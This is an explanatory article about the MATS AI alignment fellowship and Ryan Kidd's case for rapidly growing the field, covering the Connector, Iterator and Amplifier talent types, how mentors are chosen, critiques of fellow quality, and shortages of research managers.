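# MATS and Ryan Kidd on training many AI alignment researchers and the shortage of mentors

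## What MATS is and why it trains many researchers

AI safety research studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, including in situations they did not foresee. Other work covers the security of the computers that run AI and the policies under which companies build and release it. The field is small. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, puts the number of technical researchers at about 500, and *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts 489 full-time-equivalent staff in non-technical work such as governance and advocacy.

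MATS is a fellowship that prepares people to work in AI alignment by pairing them with established researchers, called mentors, for ten to twelve weeks of research. The name originally stood for ML (machine learning) Alignment and Theory Scholars, and the nonprofit that runs the program is also called MATS. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS with Christian Smith, has argued in memos, forum posts and interviews that the field must quickly grow to several times its current size. He says it most lacks people who can lead research and supervise others.

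Kidd came to the program as a participant. He told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that the pilot in late 2021 had five members, all from an introductory AI safety course in Cambridge. They spent six weeks in a part-time online reading group and then two months on research projects. Kidd, a physicist with a doctorate from Australia, visited the organisers in Berkeley during the pilot and gave them suggestions. They invited him to help with the next round, in 2022. The founders left soon afterwards and Smith joined. The program grew to 30 participants and then won funding for 60. Kidd then began to worry that his choice of mentors might steer the whole field.

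MATS has roughly doubled in size since then. For the summer 2026 cohort, it drew about 2,200 applicants and placed about 120 fellows (formerly called scholars) with some 100 mentors. It then added its first autumn cohort as part of a move to three cohorts a year. The usual figure for alumni at the start of 2026 was 446. By August MATS was reporting 631, but its *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* gives that same number for everyone who has taken part since late 2021, so it may include fellows who had not yet finished.

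Applicants choose broad tracks, such as empirical research, theory or biosecurity, and then apply to streams within them. Each stream has its own mentors and research agenda, with a central problem, methods and planned studies. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, a fellow can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor and more frequent contact by text message. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps with planning and obstacles but doesn't necessarily set the direction of the research. Fellows traditionally write a research plan midway through the program and present their results at a closing symposium.

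The streams differ a good deal within that structure. Mentors from the AI company Anthropic pitch projects at the start, let fellows try them for about a week, and assign projects in the second week. One biosecurity mentor offers two half-hour meetings a week on strategy and tells applicants not to expect help with debugging code. The Alignment Research Center, a small theory group, seats fellows in its own office, where they commonly get two or three hours a week with a mentor. Afterwards, fellows can apply for another six to twelve months of funded work, and about 80 percent of those who apply get it.

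### Too few researchers for the time available

Kidd's case for training many researchers starts from the concern that safety researchers may have little time to learn how to control AI systems that match people at most intellectual work before those systems arrive. In January 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he took 2033 as a central estimate for their arrival, with a 20 percent chance of it happening by 2028. He wanted preparation weighted towards the earlier dates because they leave the least time for research and policy.

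How many researchers would be enough? Kidd once tried to work it out, in a post that now sits in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies* on the forum LessWrong. Suppose that aligning AI takes as much labour as the Apollo program, which he put at 90,000 engineers and scientists for nine years, or 810,000 person-years. Suppose also that AI assistants make each safety researcher 30 times as productive, and that three years remain in which to use them. The division is then

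810,000 ÷ (30 × 3) = 9,000 researchers.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that the calculation was too "wacky" to be very informative. The forecasts behind the 30 and the three came from two people whose predictions he thought were inconsistent with each other, and he saw no reason to measure alignment in Apollo programs. The second objection is the more serious one because the answer scales directly with the Apollo figure, and nobody knows whether alignment will take a tenth as much work as Apollo or ten times as much.

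With around a thousand people, the AI safety field is small for its task, and it is growing more slowly than Kidd wants. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), he writes of making the field 10 to 100 times larger within eight years, but he estimates that the number of working researchers grows by 25% a year, which would make it only about six times larger in that time.

### Many agendas at once

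More researchers help only if there is separate work for them to do. In *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, planning notes dated 7 May 2023, Kidd (2023) set out his reasoning as three "cruxes", points on which agreement with the whole plan depends.

The first crux is that alignment research should run more in parallel, because existing teams may not have time to work through the problem one step after another. The field also has no settled theory, so it needs more plans, preferably ones that would fail for different reasons. For example, if three agendas each had a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 27 percent if their failures were independent, but would stay near 10 percent if all three rested on the same doubtful assumption. Kidd adds that research organisations should stay small, because one that outgrows its capacity to manage research loses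 its focus, so growth has to come from new groups. New funders will also hire leaders for AI projects whether or not the field can offer them anyone who understands alignment.

The second crux is which kind of researcher the field lacks. A research lead chooses the questions and directs others in answering them, while a contributor carries out the studies. Kidd writes that contributors are "a serial bottleneck" and leads "a parallel bottleneck", without explaining the terms. He probably means that extra contributors help an existing agenda get through its steps faster, while the number of leads limits how many agendas can run at once. As evidence, he cites the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, which had long frozen hiring but took on five people as soon as one suitable researcher joined. He also cites Redwood, which shrank partly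 because it lacked research managers. Bootcamps for engineers, by contrast, can multiply easily because they need only machine learning tutors, who are plentiful. These cases fit the claim, but they are few, and Kidd, who chose them, runs a program for producing research leads.

Garrett Baker challenged the assumption that adding people speeds up progress. Replying to the Apollo calculation, he cited the programmers' saying that nine pregnant women cannot make a baby in one month. Some research has to happen in sequence because each result determines the next question. He argued that a calculation that leaves this out will always conclude that the field has too few people and should put vastly more into growth. If sequential work is the limit, the field may still need many people, but it should accept somewhat slower growth to attract researchers who are better at that kind of work.

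Baker's point can be put as a formula. Let *S* be the years of work that must happen in order, *P* the person-years that a team can divide up, and *N* the number of researchers. The time to finish is at least

*T* = *S* + *P*/*N*.

Raising *N* shrinks only the second term. With three years left and *S* equal to four, no amount of hiring meets the deadline.

This is a serious problem for the idea that contributors speed up a given agenda. It is a less serious problem for the idea of running more agendas, because each agenda has its own *S*, and starting twenty of them raises the chance that one has a short enough path. But this only works if the paths are different enough that the promising approaches don't all have to wait for the same conceptual advance.

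Kidd partly concedes this point. In comments under its 2023 post on "mass movement building", MATS said that careful serial research would be prudent if advanced AI were further off, given the risks of growing a field fast. Kidd has also suggested that researchers could avoid long sequences of work by improving general understanding of slow agendas now and later handing them to AI systems, which might compress decades of technical work into a short period. That would reduce *S* itself, provided people could trust the AI systems doing the work.

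### Learning from a mentor, and learning sooner

The third crux is that leads develop fastest when they have mentors and work alongside other new researchers. Mentors give quick feedback, steer people away from predictable mistakes, and have what Kidd calls "latent/illegible knowledge" about doing the research, which they have never written down. Some of it goes unwritten for social reasons. Kidd told Haimes that people in the shared offices of Berkeley and London say things about AI safety that would look bad in print. His advice to fellows is "download, but don't defer", meaning that they should learn how their mentor sees the problem and then criticise that view. Several early fellows published critiques of their mentors' agendas.

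Fellows' own reports support this in part. In the winter 2023-24 cohort, 38 percent of fellows named mentorship as the most valuable element of the program. Fellows also rated their research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, 1.35 points higher on a ten-point scale by the end. But in a 2025 MATS survey, alumni gave mixed reasons for the program's effect on them: improved skill (32 mentions), a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from the mentor (21). So a good part of what a mentor provides may be an endorsement that employers trust, which helps the fellow but adds less to the field than knowledge would. The alumni who answer such surveys also tend to be the successful ones.

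MATS gives its scarce places to the people it can bring fastest to the point of leading research or building up the field, so that they can then take on others, rather than to the people whose lives it would change most. "We're not picking the people that we can have the largest delta for," Kidd told Haimes. In the 2023 post, he described the typical fellow as a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and said that fellows generally came from communities already concerned with AI risk.

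When members of the winter 2023-24 cohort were asked what they would have been doing without MATS, 24 percent said independent alignment research without a mentor and 13 percent said independent alignment research with one. Another 21 percent would have been working at a technology company outside alignment, and 13 percent would have been taking classes. So at most 37 percent would have been doing alignment research that winter anyway, and for them MATS improved it or sped it up. Some of the others, such as those taking classes, may well have been heading for the field already, but the program plainly redirects some people too.

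People disagree about whether fellows still arrive committed. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, wrote in reply to Kidd's 2025 post that half of recent fellows could not really explain why AI might threaten human existence. Kidd disagreed, based on his own experience, but granted that fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on strategy documents, which he thinks is an improvement. Someone who attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts reported meeting a few people in the later one who were not particularly concerned about the risk, though most were very concerned. This person had also polled fellows and found that a significant minority seemed to have pre-ordered a new book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, which they took as a fairly good proxy for serious engagement with the risk. Pre-orders are a loose measure, and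 the commenter gave no comparable figure for the fourth cohort. The dispute matters because a well-paying employer can more easily redirect someone with weaker convictions.

### Fellows who make AI more powerful

Capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, needs many of the same skills as technical safety research. Critics of rapid growth therefore worry that training programs supply staff to the companies whose progress determines how much time safety researchers have. Kidd's first answer, in the 2023 post, was that most fellows would have ended up in AI or machine learning anyway. He added that MATS paid well below an industry internship, which put off people who mainly wanted money.

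Kidd also estimated that one more median fellow working on safety makes up for 5 to 10 more median capabilities researchers. Taken at face value, the low end of that range means a cohort of 60 would break even with 10 members in safety and 50 in capabilities. Kidd thought it very unlikely that even one to five members per cohort would go into capabilities work.

The estimate rests on the stated assumptions that most capabilities researchers do work with little bearing on dangerous AI (his example is image generation) and that safety still has easy discoveries left because it is neglected. It also rests on an unstated assumption that looks shakier, that a fellow who moves to capabilities work becomes a *median* capabilities researcher. MATS selects hard for technical skill. In the winter 2023-24 cohort, 40 percent of accepted fellows had perfect scores on a programming test, compared with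 15 percent of applicants. If a gifted recruit at a leading company does as much as 50 median capabilities researchers, that one person cancels out the work of 5 to 10 fellows in safety.

Counting jobs also assumes that safety work doesn't advance capabilities, but Kidd thinks it does. "All safety work is capabilities work", he said in January 2026. His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Its developers meant it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell, which drew money into building stronger ones. Kidd was "50-50" on whether that work had sped up capabilities unnecessarily, and thought somebody else would soon have done it.

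A commenter on the 2025 post, who had helped recruit for MIRI's workshops between 2018 and 2020, gave a different warning. The recruiter's most obvious effect on anyone was on a participant who was uninterested in AI safety when they began talking and had decided to work on it by the end. A few months later, that person left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI. The recruiter called this "paradoxical impact", after drugs that produce the reverse of their intended effect, but still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm. The worry is that a recruiter spends a few hours with someone who then works for decades, and can neither see nor control much of what that person does.

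Surveys are bad at detecting this. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, from a team at the funder Coefficient Giving, argues for training programs partly from surveys and interviews. These show large effects on people who work on AI safety now, a group that would not include the workshop participant who went to OpenAI.

Kidd replied that, by his estimate, only about 2 percent of MATS alumni work on capabilities at the leading AI companies. He had also written that 27 percent were at frontier labs, and the recruiter answered that in Kidd's position this figure would be far more alarming than what had happened at the workshops. Kidd then corrected the figure, explaining that 27 percent of the alumni working in AI safety were at for-profit companies of any kind, which is 22 percent of all alumni. He thinks safety work at such companies is good on balance. He also accepted that companies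 that look respectable today may not look so later, as happened with OpenAI, and that a field growing fast enough to matter will send some people into harmful work.

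## Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS interviewed other people in the field to test Kidd's claim that it lacks research leads. A MATS team including yams (a forum username), Jones and Kidd published the results in May 2024 as *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. The team found the claim only partly true and sorted researchers into three types, where Kidd had used two.

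The team held 31 anonymous interviews, each lasting 30 to 120 minutes, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, social scientists, strategists, funders and policy experts. It condensed them into a "distilled consensus" of the views it thought valuable and responsible to share. This protects the interviewees, but readers can't tell whether a finding came from 25 people or from four, or whether anyone strongly disagreed. Kidd later described the group to Haimes as leaders or hiring managers at the major safety labs, which is narrower than the published list. The rankings leave out governance organisations because the team doubted that it had enough data on them. Interviewees' predictions about future needs also differed, so the findings describe early 2024.

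### The three types

A Connector is a strong conceptual thinker who links current experiments to theory. Most Connectors can design and run experiments, but they use their own theoretical understanding of the problem to decide which ones matter. yams and colleagues give Paul Christiano (who founded the Alignment Research Center), Shlegeris, Evan Hubinger (the first MATS mentor) and Alex Turner as examples.

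Connectors take a long time to become useful because they first have to absorb many rival ways of thinking about AI risk. Interviewees repeatedly said that Connectors need people to argue with regularly, in addition to study and experiments. Kidd told Haimes that he once asked Shlegeris how to produce more people like Shlegeris, and got a reading list of game theory, evolutionary biology, history and psychology. Experienced Connectors can change the direction of the whole field, but inexperienced ones tend to contribute little, and it is very hard to predict which of them will succeed. A few interviewees trusted intelligence measures or programming tests to predict this, but the method with the most support was a series of long conversations with several experts, usually over weeks.

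An Iterator is a strong experimental researcher who works in fast cycles, learning from each test and having the next one ready as soon as the computers are free. Ethan Perez is the central example, and the authors also name Neel Nanda, Chris Olah and Dan Hendrycks. Some Iterators never lead a team. The authors divide only this type by experience. A new Iterator may be content to work on something because other people say it's useful. An experienced one makes strong predictions about experimental results, acts on those results without having to write out the reasoning, and may have developed research taste.

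Iterators are easier to spot, since nearly all of them have already proved themselves in engineering or academia. Of two postdocs with equal time in academia, the authors would pick the one with more papers of the same quality. Of two people with the same score on CodeSignal, a timed programming test, they would pick the one who finished sooner. These measures are crude, because one good paper can take ten times as much work as another, and a fast programmer may write code that nobody else can maintain.

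Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but are best at managing people and projects or communicating. They seldom supply the research ideas. They run field-building organisations or act as deputy to someone with stronger research taste. Kidd compares the role to that of a technical program manager in a software company, who may write little code but has to understand the people who do. Amplifiers' backgrounds vary so much that it is hard to say what to look for, though management experience is one strong sign. They develop as people do in most professions, by taking on more responsibility at work.

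The authors treat the types as loose and say that few people fit only one. Suppose an applicant has a doctorate in physics and three papers on testing language models, then spent two years running a six-person data team at a start-up. Her papers make her look like an Iterator, and her last job makes her look like an Amplifier. A safety team at an AI company would care most about how quickly she could get experiments running in its code, and it would hire a faster programmer if two years of management had slowed her down. An organisation with 20 staff might value her management experience most. One with five staff would have no team for her to manage, so it would hire her only for her experiments. So her type depends partly on who is hiring, and a program that admitted people on programming speed alone might turn her away before any employer saw her. Kidd himself told Haimes that he was an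 Iterator as a doctoral student in quantum physics, and he now identifies more with the Amplifier role.

### What employers wanted

The authors ranked the types by how much each kind of employer or funder wanted them.

| Employer or funder | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
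| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Safety teams at the AI companies wanted experienced Iterators to work through a large backlog of experiments, along with questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. They also required very strong software skills, because many developers would be overwhelmed by a codebase as large as theirs. Small organisations wanted Iterators too. They were short of money and their founders could usually manage everyone, so they didn't have a strong need for Amplifiers until they approached about 20 staff.

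Funders of independent researchers said they had plenty of talented applicants, but would rather see more proposals in a few established directions than many speculative new agendas. The authors inferred from this that funders favour Iterators. Academics, who don't appear in the ranking, also mainly wanted Iterators, though they rated Connectors more highly than the companies or the small organisations did.

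Few employers wanted Connectors. A small organisation usually exists because one Connector needed a team to pursue an idea, and a second person with a different idea doesn't help much. Even a highly respected Connector could be a poor fit if the leadership didn't share their views. One interviewee, asked whether their organisation could use another "big ideas" person, said the ideas would have to be really good, because plenty of such people had ideas that weren't very good. Most organisations would still have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a strong record. So many aspiring Connectors were applying to MATS and similar programs that the authors suspected the field was attracting too many inexperienced ones.

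Temperament mattered as well. Several growing organisations had been looking for an Amplifier with research vision, but they noticed that people with vision tended to be worse at compromise, so they decided to hire for people skills instead.

MATS concluded that it should weight its cohorts towards Iterators, who are comparatively easy to identify, train and place, and avoid decisions that select strongly against Amplifiers. It would give Connectors frequent contact with other researchers but let them direct their own development, without judging them much on what they produced in ten weeks.

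The first conclusion depends on the authors' belief that Iterators with enough experience will often fit Connector jobs too. If they are right, MATS loses little by admitting fewer Connectors. But the authors also write that by far the best training for reasoning about AI safety is to spend a lot of time reasoning about AI safety, and an Iterator spends much of that time running experiments. Perez is the only person they single out as having developed strong research taste through experiments, and they qualify even that with "arguably".

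MATS took longer to act on the second conclusion. About 18 months after the study, Kidd told Haimes that relatively few alumni had gone into Amplifier roles and that the field still had no good process for training people for them. MATS added a track for founders, field-builders and generalists in autumn 2026.

### Employers' wishes and the field's needs

Employers know whom they want to hire, but the field as a whole may need different people. A commenter named Jamie thought that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need was a bit like asking a company how many CEOs it wants, when it wants one and already has one. A new Connector may be most useful in an organisation that doesn't exist yet, which MATS couldn't have interviewed. One author replied that they had deliberately said little about the founders new organisations need, because that depends on larger questions of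 strategy. The author thus more or less conceded Jamie's point, and the ranking is a guide to jobs and grants that already exist.

The funders' answers are better evidence against Connectors, since a funder has no single agenda to staff and could pay for new ones. Jamie found those answers surprising too. But the funders' preference may partly reflect how hard it is to judge new ideas, since a proposal in an established direction can be checked against earlier work and a new one has much less to compare it with.

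Another commenter pointed out that each person added to the same research direction contributes less than the one before. If 100 people already work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, they have probably made most of the easy discoveries, and the next Iterator will make fewer. One of the authors replied that the interviewees worked on many different agendas, each of which could probably absorb more than 100 Iterators if it had enough managers and, to a lesser extent, money. The author would raise the commenter's figure of 100 by "a few" orders of magnitude, which means tens of thousands of people on one agenda, when the whole field has around a thousand. The backlog shows that there is plenty of work to do, but the thousandth experiment on an agenda may be worth much less than the tenth, or than a first attempt at something new.

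The same author mentioned two very different mixtures of people. Many interviewees had asked for something like 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. But the author also thought that five Iterators, one Amplifier and one Connector would get more done in interpretability than 30 Iterators. In a cohort of 120, the first mixture gives two to four Connectors and the second gives 17. The author gave the second only to illustrate why mixed teams work better, but the gap shows that the right number of Connectors is still largely unclear from the interviews.

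The ranking doesn't hold for every team at the companies either. A commenter from Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that the team most needed to hire managers, and that research engineers mattered more than the study suggested. The reply was that research engineers are mostly Iterators with different technical requirements, and that one manager makes room for five to ten Iterators, so a training program should still produce more Iterators.

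Haimes raised a blunter objection from a friend, who had told him that the field was training paralegals when it lacked lawyers, meaning people who start new lines of research. Kidd answered that an Iterator does much more than carry out instructions. Iterators have strong research taste and form their own hypotheses, but within an existing framework, as he had done in physics. Applicants to Nanda's stream, for example, come up with original research directions during a ten-hour test. Kidd added that the Connectors who run labs tell him they have more ideas than they can execute. He also asked how people who dismiss all the current ideas and want radically new ones would recognise a good idea.

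Kidd's description fits an experienced Iterator much better than a new one who works on whatever others recommend, and MATS mostly trains people early in their research careers. Haimes had met one or two alumni with very good technical skills who were weaker than he wanted at forming a hypothesis and testing it rigorously. The heads of labs may well be right about whether the field needs more ideas, but Iterators would be working on the lab heads' own ideas, so the heads would probably give the same answer even if they were wrong.

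The demand may also be temporary. When MATS interviewed employers again in late 2025, most technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experimental work.

### Whether fellows have got worse

A program that serves employers who mainly want experimental skill may end up with fellows who run good experiments but have thought little about why those experiments matter. Concern about quality goes back at least to an influential 2022 memo, which argued that "mass movement building" would dilute the field. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd wrote that he didn't really understand this concern. He argued that if outreach brought in many weak candidates, funders and selective programs could keep their standards high, and forums could moderate more strictly. He also expected a larger field to achieve more in total even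 if the average researcher became worse.

Habryka replied that filtering isn't that simple, because people who feel entitled to a place or a grant and don't get one start working against the filter, which makes almost every way of judging talent less reliable. Another commenter mentioned Eternal September, the period from 1993 when new users joined the discussion network Usenet faster than the old ones could teach them its customs. The commenter added that filtering uses up the time of highly skilled people and does nothing for the local groups where newcomers learn before they apply to MATS, and that weaker peers in those groups would hold back the strong ones.

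Kidd said that the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years. Habryka was astonished. He thought the quality of the median participant had obviously gone down continuously over the last few cohorts, and he claimed in the same exchange that half of fellows couldn't explain the existential risk.

Kidd answered that the acceptance rate had fallen from 33 percent in summer 2022 to 4.3 percent in summer 2025, or about 7 percent if counting only applicants who completed every stage. He added that mentors' ratings, CodeSignal scores and job placements had consistently improved. The acceptance rate has since risen to about 5.5 percent for summer 2026, based on figures from MATS (2026) and MATS's *Summer 2026* page.

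An acceptance rate can't settle the argument, because it falls whenever the number of applicants grows faster than the number of places, whoever the applicants are. Suppose 90 people apply in the first year, half of whom have thought hard about the risk from AI, and the program takes the 30 best programmers. A few years later 2,000 people apply, 100 of whom have thought hard about the risk, and the program takes the 90 best programmers. If programming skill is unrelated to having thought hard about the risk, the first cohort will contain about 15 people who have done so and the second about five. Yet the acceptance rate has dropped from 33 percent to 4.5 percent, and the test scores have probably gone up. Habryka went further and said that his account predicts a falling rate, since more competition for places means more pressure to game the selection. Kidd replied that he hadn't offered the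 rate as a rebuttal in its own right.

Mentors' ratings are better evidence because a mentor has worked with the fellow for weeks, but the mentors have changed too. Habryka guessed that ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted little besides machine learning skill, and MATS had become good at supplying it. Kidd said this was basically correct and that he saw it as "a feature, not a bug". He thought Habryka was noticing a shift from theoretical to experimental mentors and agendas. The share of fellows with a strong Connector disposition seemed to have fallen, although Kidd thought their number had generally grown with the program. Separating better fellows from less demanding mentors would require ratings by the same mentors over several cohorts, which Habryka asked about but nobody provided.

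Kidd and Habryka largely agree about what has changed but disagree about how much it matters. Both think people can often learn strategy and research taste on the job, but Habryka is pessimistic about recruiting people who don't already seem to care deeply about the risk. One MATS mentor in the discussion was less interested in whether technical researchers cared about the risk than in whether they wanted to understand how intelligence works, and found few fellows who did. The mentor thought a large majority of the projects at the latest poster session looked "shallow" and partly blamed incentives, since fellows' careers benefit most from results that others can easily see. For the next cohort, the mentor picked people who would be happy to sit and think for the whole program, which is close to what the 2024 study recommended for Connectors.

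Habryka also doubted that the three types are real or capture much of what matters. They do seem to describe the jobs that employers were trying to fill, which was their purpose. They are much less useful in an argument about quality, because someone can be an Iterator without understanding the risk or being able to tell an important experiment from a merely feasible one.

The person who attended the fourth and eighth cohorts, two years apart, guessed that quality had gone down slightly. They remembered more very impressive people in the fourth, but also more very incompetent ones. That is one person's memory, but it suggests that both sides could be partly right if selection has made fellows more alike. For example, if ability scores followed a bell curve, an early cohort might average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and a later one 5.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The later cohort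 would be better on average, but about 2.3 percent of the early one would score above 9, against about 0.02 percent of the later one. Kidd told Haimes that he expects most of the program's impact to come from relatively few people, so losing a few outstanding fellows could easily reduce that impact more than a better average would increase it.

Fellows who don't form their own view of the risk have to rely on their mentor's. In its 2023 post, MATS took seriously the concern that fellows might defer to mentors and leave important assumptions unexamined, lowering the quality of thinking in the field. It tried to mix people from different streams in housing and discussion groups, and invited speakers with opposing views. Several fellows changed mentors partway through the program. Fellows also had to write a research plan midway through, naming the threat they were working on, explaining how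 their research would help and setting deadlines.

Some of these safeguards are now weaker. By 2024 MATS had made introductory reading and discussion groups optional because fellows rated the compulsory version lower, and Kidd says its strategy workshops have drawn little interest. But fellows' ratings of a reading list are a poor guide to whether they needed to read it. MATS has kept the research plan, which together with mentors' feedback largely determines who gets an extension. MATS extended 75 percent of fellows in one recent cohort, so not many can be missing out on an extension because of their plans.

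MATS also defers to others' judgement, relying heavily on a committee of experts to choose its mentors, who then choose most of the fellows. A commenter named Jeremy, who called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation he had encountered, thought most of its new mentors were working on easy but useless problems. In his view, Kidd can't pass responsibility for that to a committee, even if most of the field agrees with the committee. Kidd disagreed about the research but granted that choosing the committee's members introduces some bias.

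## Which people are scarce: mentors, research leads or managers

Kidd told Haimes that "mentorship is the main bottleneck in AI safety". That could mean that too few experienced researchers are willing to mentor, or that too few of the willing ones would do it well. The field could also be short of research leads, or of managers at the organisations that employ researchers. These shortages need different remedies. A fellowship could attract more mentors by paying them or saving them time, but that wouldn't help a company whose managers already supervise 18 people each.

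### Willing mentors

For winter 2024-25, MATS planned to take 80 fellows. The 87 people who applied to mentor expected to take 223 fellows in total, nearly three times as many. One commenter called the number of mentor applicants "wild", having assumed that senior researchers were too busy to supervise anyone.

The number has kept growing, and MATS has turned away a larger share of applicants. The table combines MATS's account with figures that Kidd gave to Haimes and posted in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*. A commenter estimated the rate for summer 2025 from the 55 mentors then on the MATS website.

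| Cohort | Applied to mentor | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | – | 100% |
| Winter 2024-25 | 87 | 44% |
| Summer 2025 | 115 | about 48% |
| Winter 2026 | – | 27% |
| Summer 2026 | 275 | about 20% |

MATS has enough volunteers to mentor its fellows, but they are volunteering for a few months of part-time supervision, during which MATS pays the fellows and provides a research manager. Fewer might agree to supervise a new employee for years.

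MATS aimed for 80 fellows but accepted 77, even though mentors had requested 223. Some of the mentors it chose took fewer fellows than it offered them. MATS gave the spare places to other mentors and brought in more mentors from its waiting list, but three places remained unfilled. It could presumably have filled them by accepting mentors it had rated lower.

### Mentors who are good enough

To choose mentors for that winter, MATS listed about 100 possible advisors and invited 30, of whom 12 took part. The 12 came from research nonprofits, safety teams at AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers. They mostly reviewed mentor applicants in their own field and scored each one from 1 to 10. They could also suggest a minimum and ideal number of fellows for the applicant, state their confidence in the score and declare any conflict of interest. The median applicant had four reviews, and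 all but one had at least three.

MATS then looked mainly at the average scores, taking account of confidence and conflicts. It generally accepted applicants who scored 7 or higher. Among those who scored between 5 and 7, it picked people who would make the research more varied, partly because it suspected its advisors shared biases. In neglected areas, it paid special attention to the specialists' scores. The number of fellows each mentor got depended on the advisors' recommendations and, for returning mentors, on ratings from earlier fellows and research managers. MATS also accepted one late applicant who was very prominent in the field.

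This produced 38 mentors. Half of the advisors worked on interpretability, but only 7 of the 24 applicants in that track got in, compared with 11 of 18 in oversight and control, which deals with supervising AI systems and limiting the harm they can do. The advisors therefore don't seem to have simply favoured their own subjects.

MATS may have rejected some good mentors, because it set the cut-offs at 5 and 7 partly to end up with about 80 fellows. With 160 places, it could have set them lower. Kidd told Haimes that at least 100 of the mentors MATS turns away, and maybe 150, are above its bar for excellence, and that he shares their names with other training programs. If he is right, the supply of good mentors isn't the main limit on short fellowships either, since these also need funding for places and people to run them.

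By summer 2026 MATS had 30 advisors. It accepted roughly the top 10 percent of mentor applicants outright and rejected the bottom 40 percent. About half of the mentors it accepted came from the group in between, where it relied on past ratings for returning mentors and looked for neglected research among new ones. That works out to about 55 mentors. The cohort is usually said to have about 100, so MATS may have added others later or counted co-mentors separately.

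All of this depends on the advisors' judgement. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of MATS, consulted a group of experts about its own grants, and Kidd modelled the committee on that group. Haimes worried that MATS was choosing mentors to please its funder. Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving trusts the process and that MATS hasn't consulted the funder on these decisions for at least two and a half years. This answers the worry about interference, but if these experts underrate a researcher, both MATS and the funder could still turn that researcher down.

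MATS at first kept the advisors' names private so that they could be honest. A commenter objected that outsiders couldn't judge the advisors from statistics about their employers and fields alone. MATS later named ten of the twelve, including Shlegeris, Perez and Nanda.

Jeremy, the commenter who thought most new MATS mentors were working on useless problems, also complained that MATS had "kicked out" nearly all the mentors who worked on real problems in technical alignment. Kidd replied that this referred to two people. He wrote that both did important research and had a lot of support from PIBBSS, another research fellowship, and that one seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a fellow. He called it a tough decision that relied on feedback from past fellows and on a committee that included experts in the mentors' field. He said he had offered both help with hiring. Jeremy confirmed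 that he had meant these two and said he didn't know the details.

Two mentors are weak evidence of a purge. In winter 2024-25, MATS accepted 6 of the 15 applicants in its agency track, which covers much of the more theoretical work, a slightly lower rate than for applicants overall. But average scores favour research that nobody dislikes. An applicant with scores of 7, 7, 7 and 7 gets in automatically, while one with 10, 9, 3 and 2 averages 6 and gets in only if MATS makes an exception for variety, even though two experts think the work is outstanding. In a field with no settled theory, some of the best ideas will probably divide experts like this.

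### Research leads and managers

The 2024 talent study by yams and colleagues only partly confirmed the shortage of research leads. According to a footnote, the shortage was mostly at mid-sized organisations that wanted more leadership, and even there, people skills often mattered more than insight into research strategy.

Existing organisations often needed managers, which counts against Kidd's emphasis on research leads, at least for those organisations. Anthropic's interpretability team needed managers most, and predicted that a lack of them would limit its growth. Its manager roles were hard to fill because the team wanted people with experience in a research or engineering setting, skill at managing people and projects, and enthusiasm for its agenda.

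One of the study's authors estimated that a manager is worth 2.5 to 5 employees. The estimate uses the figure of 5 to 10 Iterators per manager and credits the manager with about half of what those Iterators produce, though the half is a guess. It also assumes that the organisation couldn't have taken on those Iterators without the manager and can find them once the manager arrives. The author added that many organisations promote managers from within, which reduces the number they need to recruit. A company that is desperate for managers can also ask less of each one, as Google DeepMind does by separating people managers from research leads.

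MATS has a lower figure for its own research managers. On average, fellows estimate that they get 18 percent more done because of research management. A manager with about six fellows would then add

6 × 0.18 = 1.08,

or roughly the output of one extra fellow. Daniel Filan, who worked as a senior research manager at MATS and gave this calculation, thought it plausible but not obvious that the numbers could be taken at face value. Fellows have to guess how they would have done without a manager, and their guesses vary a lot. One former fellow commented that theirs had more than doubled their productivity.

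The two estimates differ mainly because the MATS figure is based on how much a manager speeds up people who would have been there anyway, while the 2024 estimate is based on the extra people an employer can hire because it has the manager. If hiring more research managers would let MATS take more fellows, its figure is too low. Research managers may already be having this effect, since their planning and coordination probably leaves each mentor time for more fellows.

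More recent reports also suggest that managers are scarce. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that people at OpenAI were managing 10 to 20 others, and that one person in alignment science at Anthropic was managing 18. Those numbers are about twice the 2024 estimate of 5 to 10, although some companies may prefer few layers of management.

In January 2026, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours called research management a "substantial bottleneck" in *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*. It explains that the job takes some familiarity with safety research, interpersonal skill and management experience, and that people who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves. It also reports a lack of executives who have managed and grown teams of 30 or more. 80,000 Hours drew on a conversation with Kidd and writes that other leaders, whom it does not name, say similar things,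 so the article is only partly independent support for his view.

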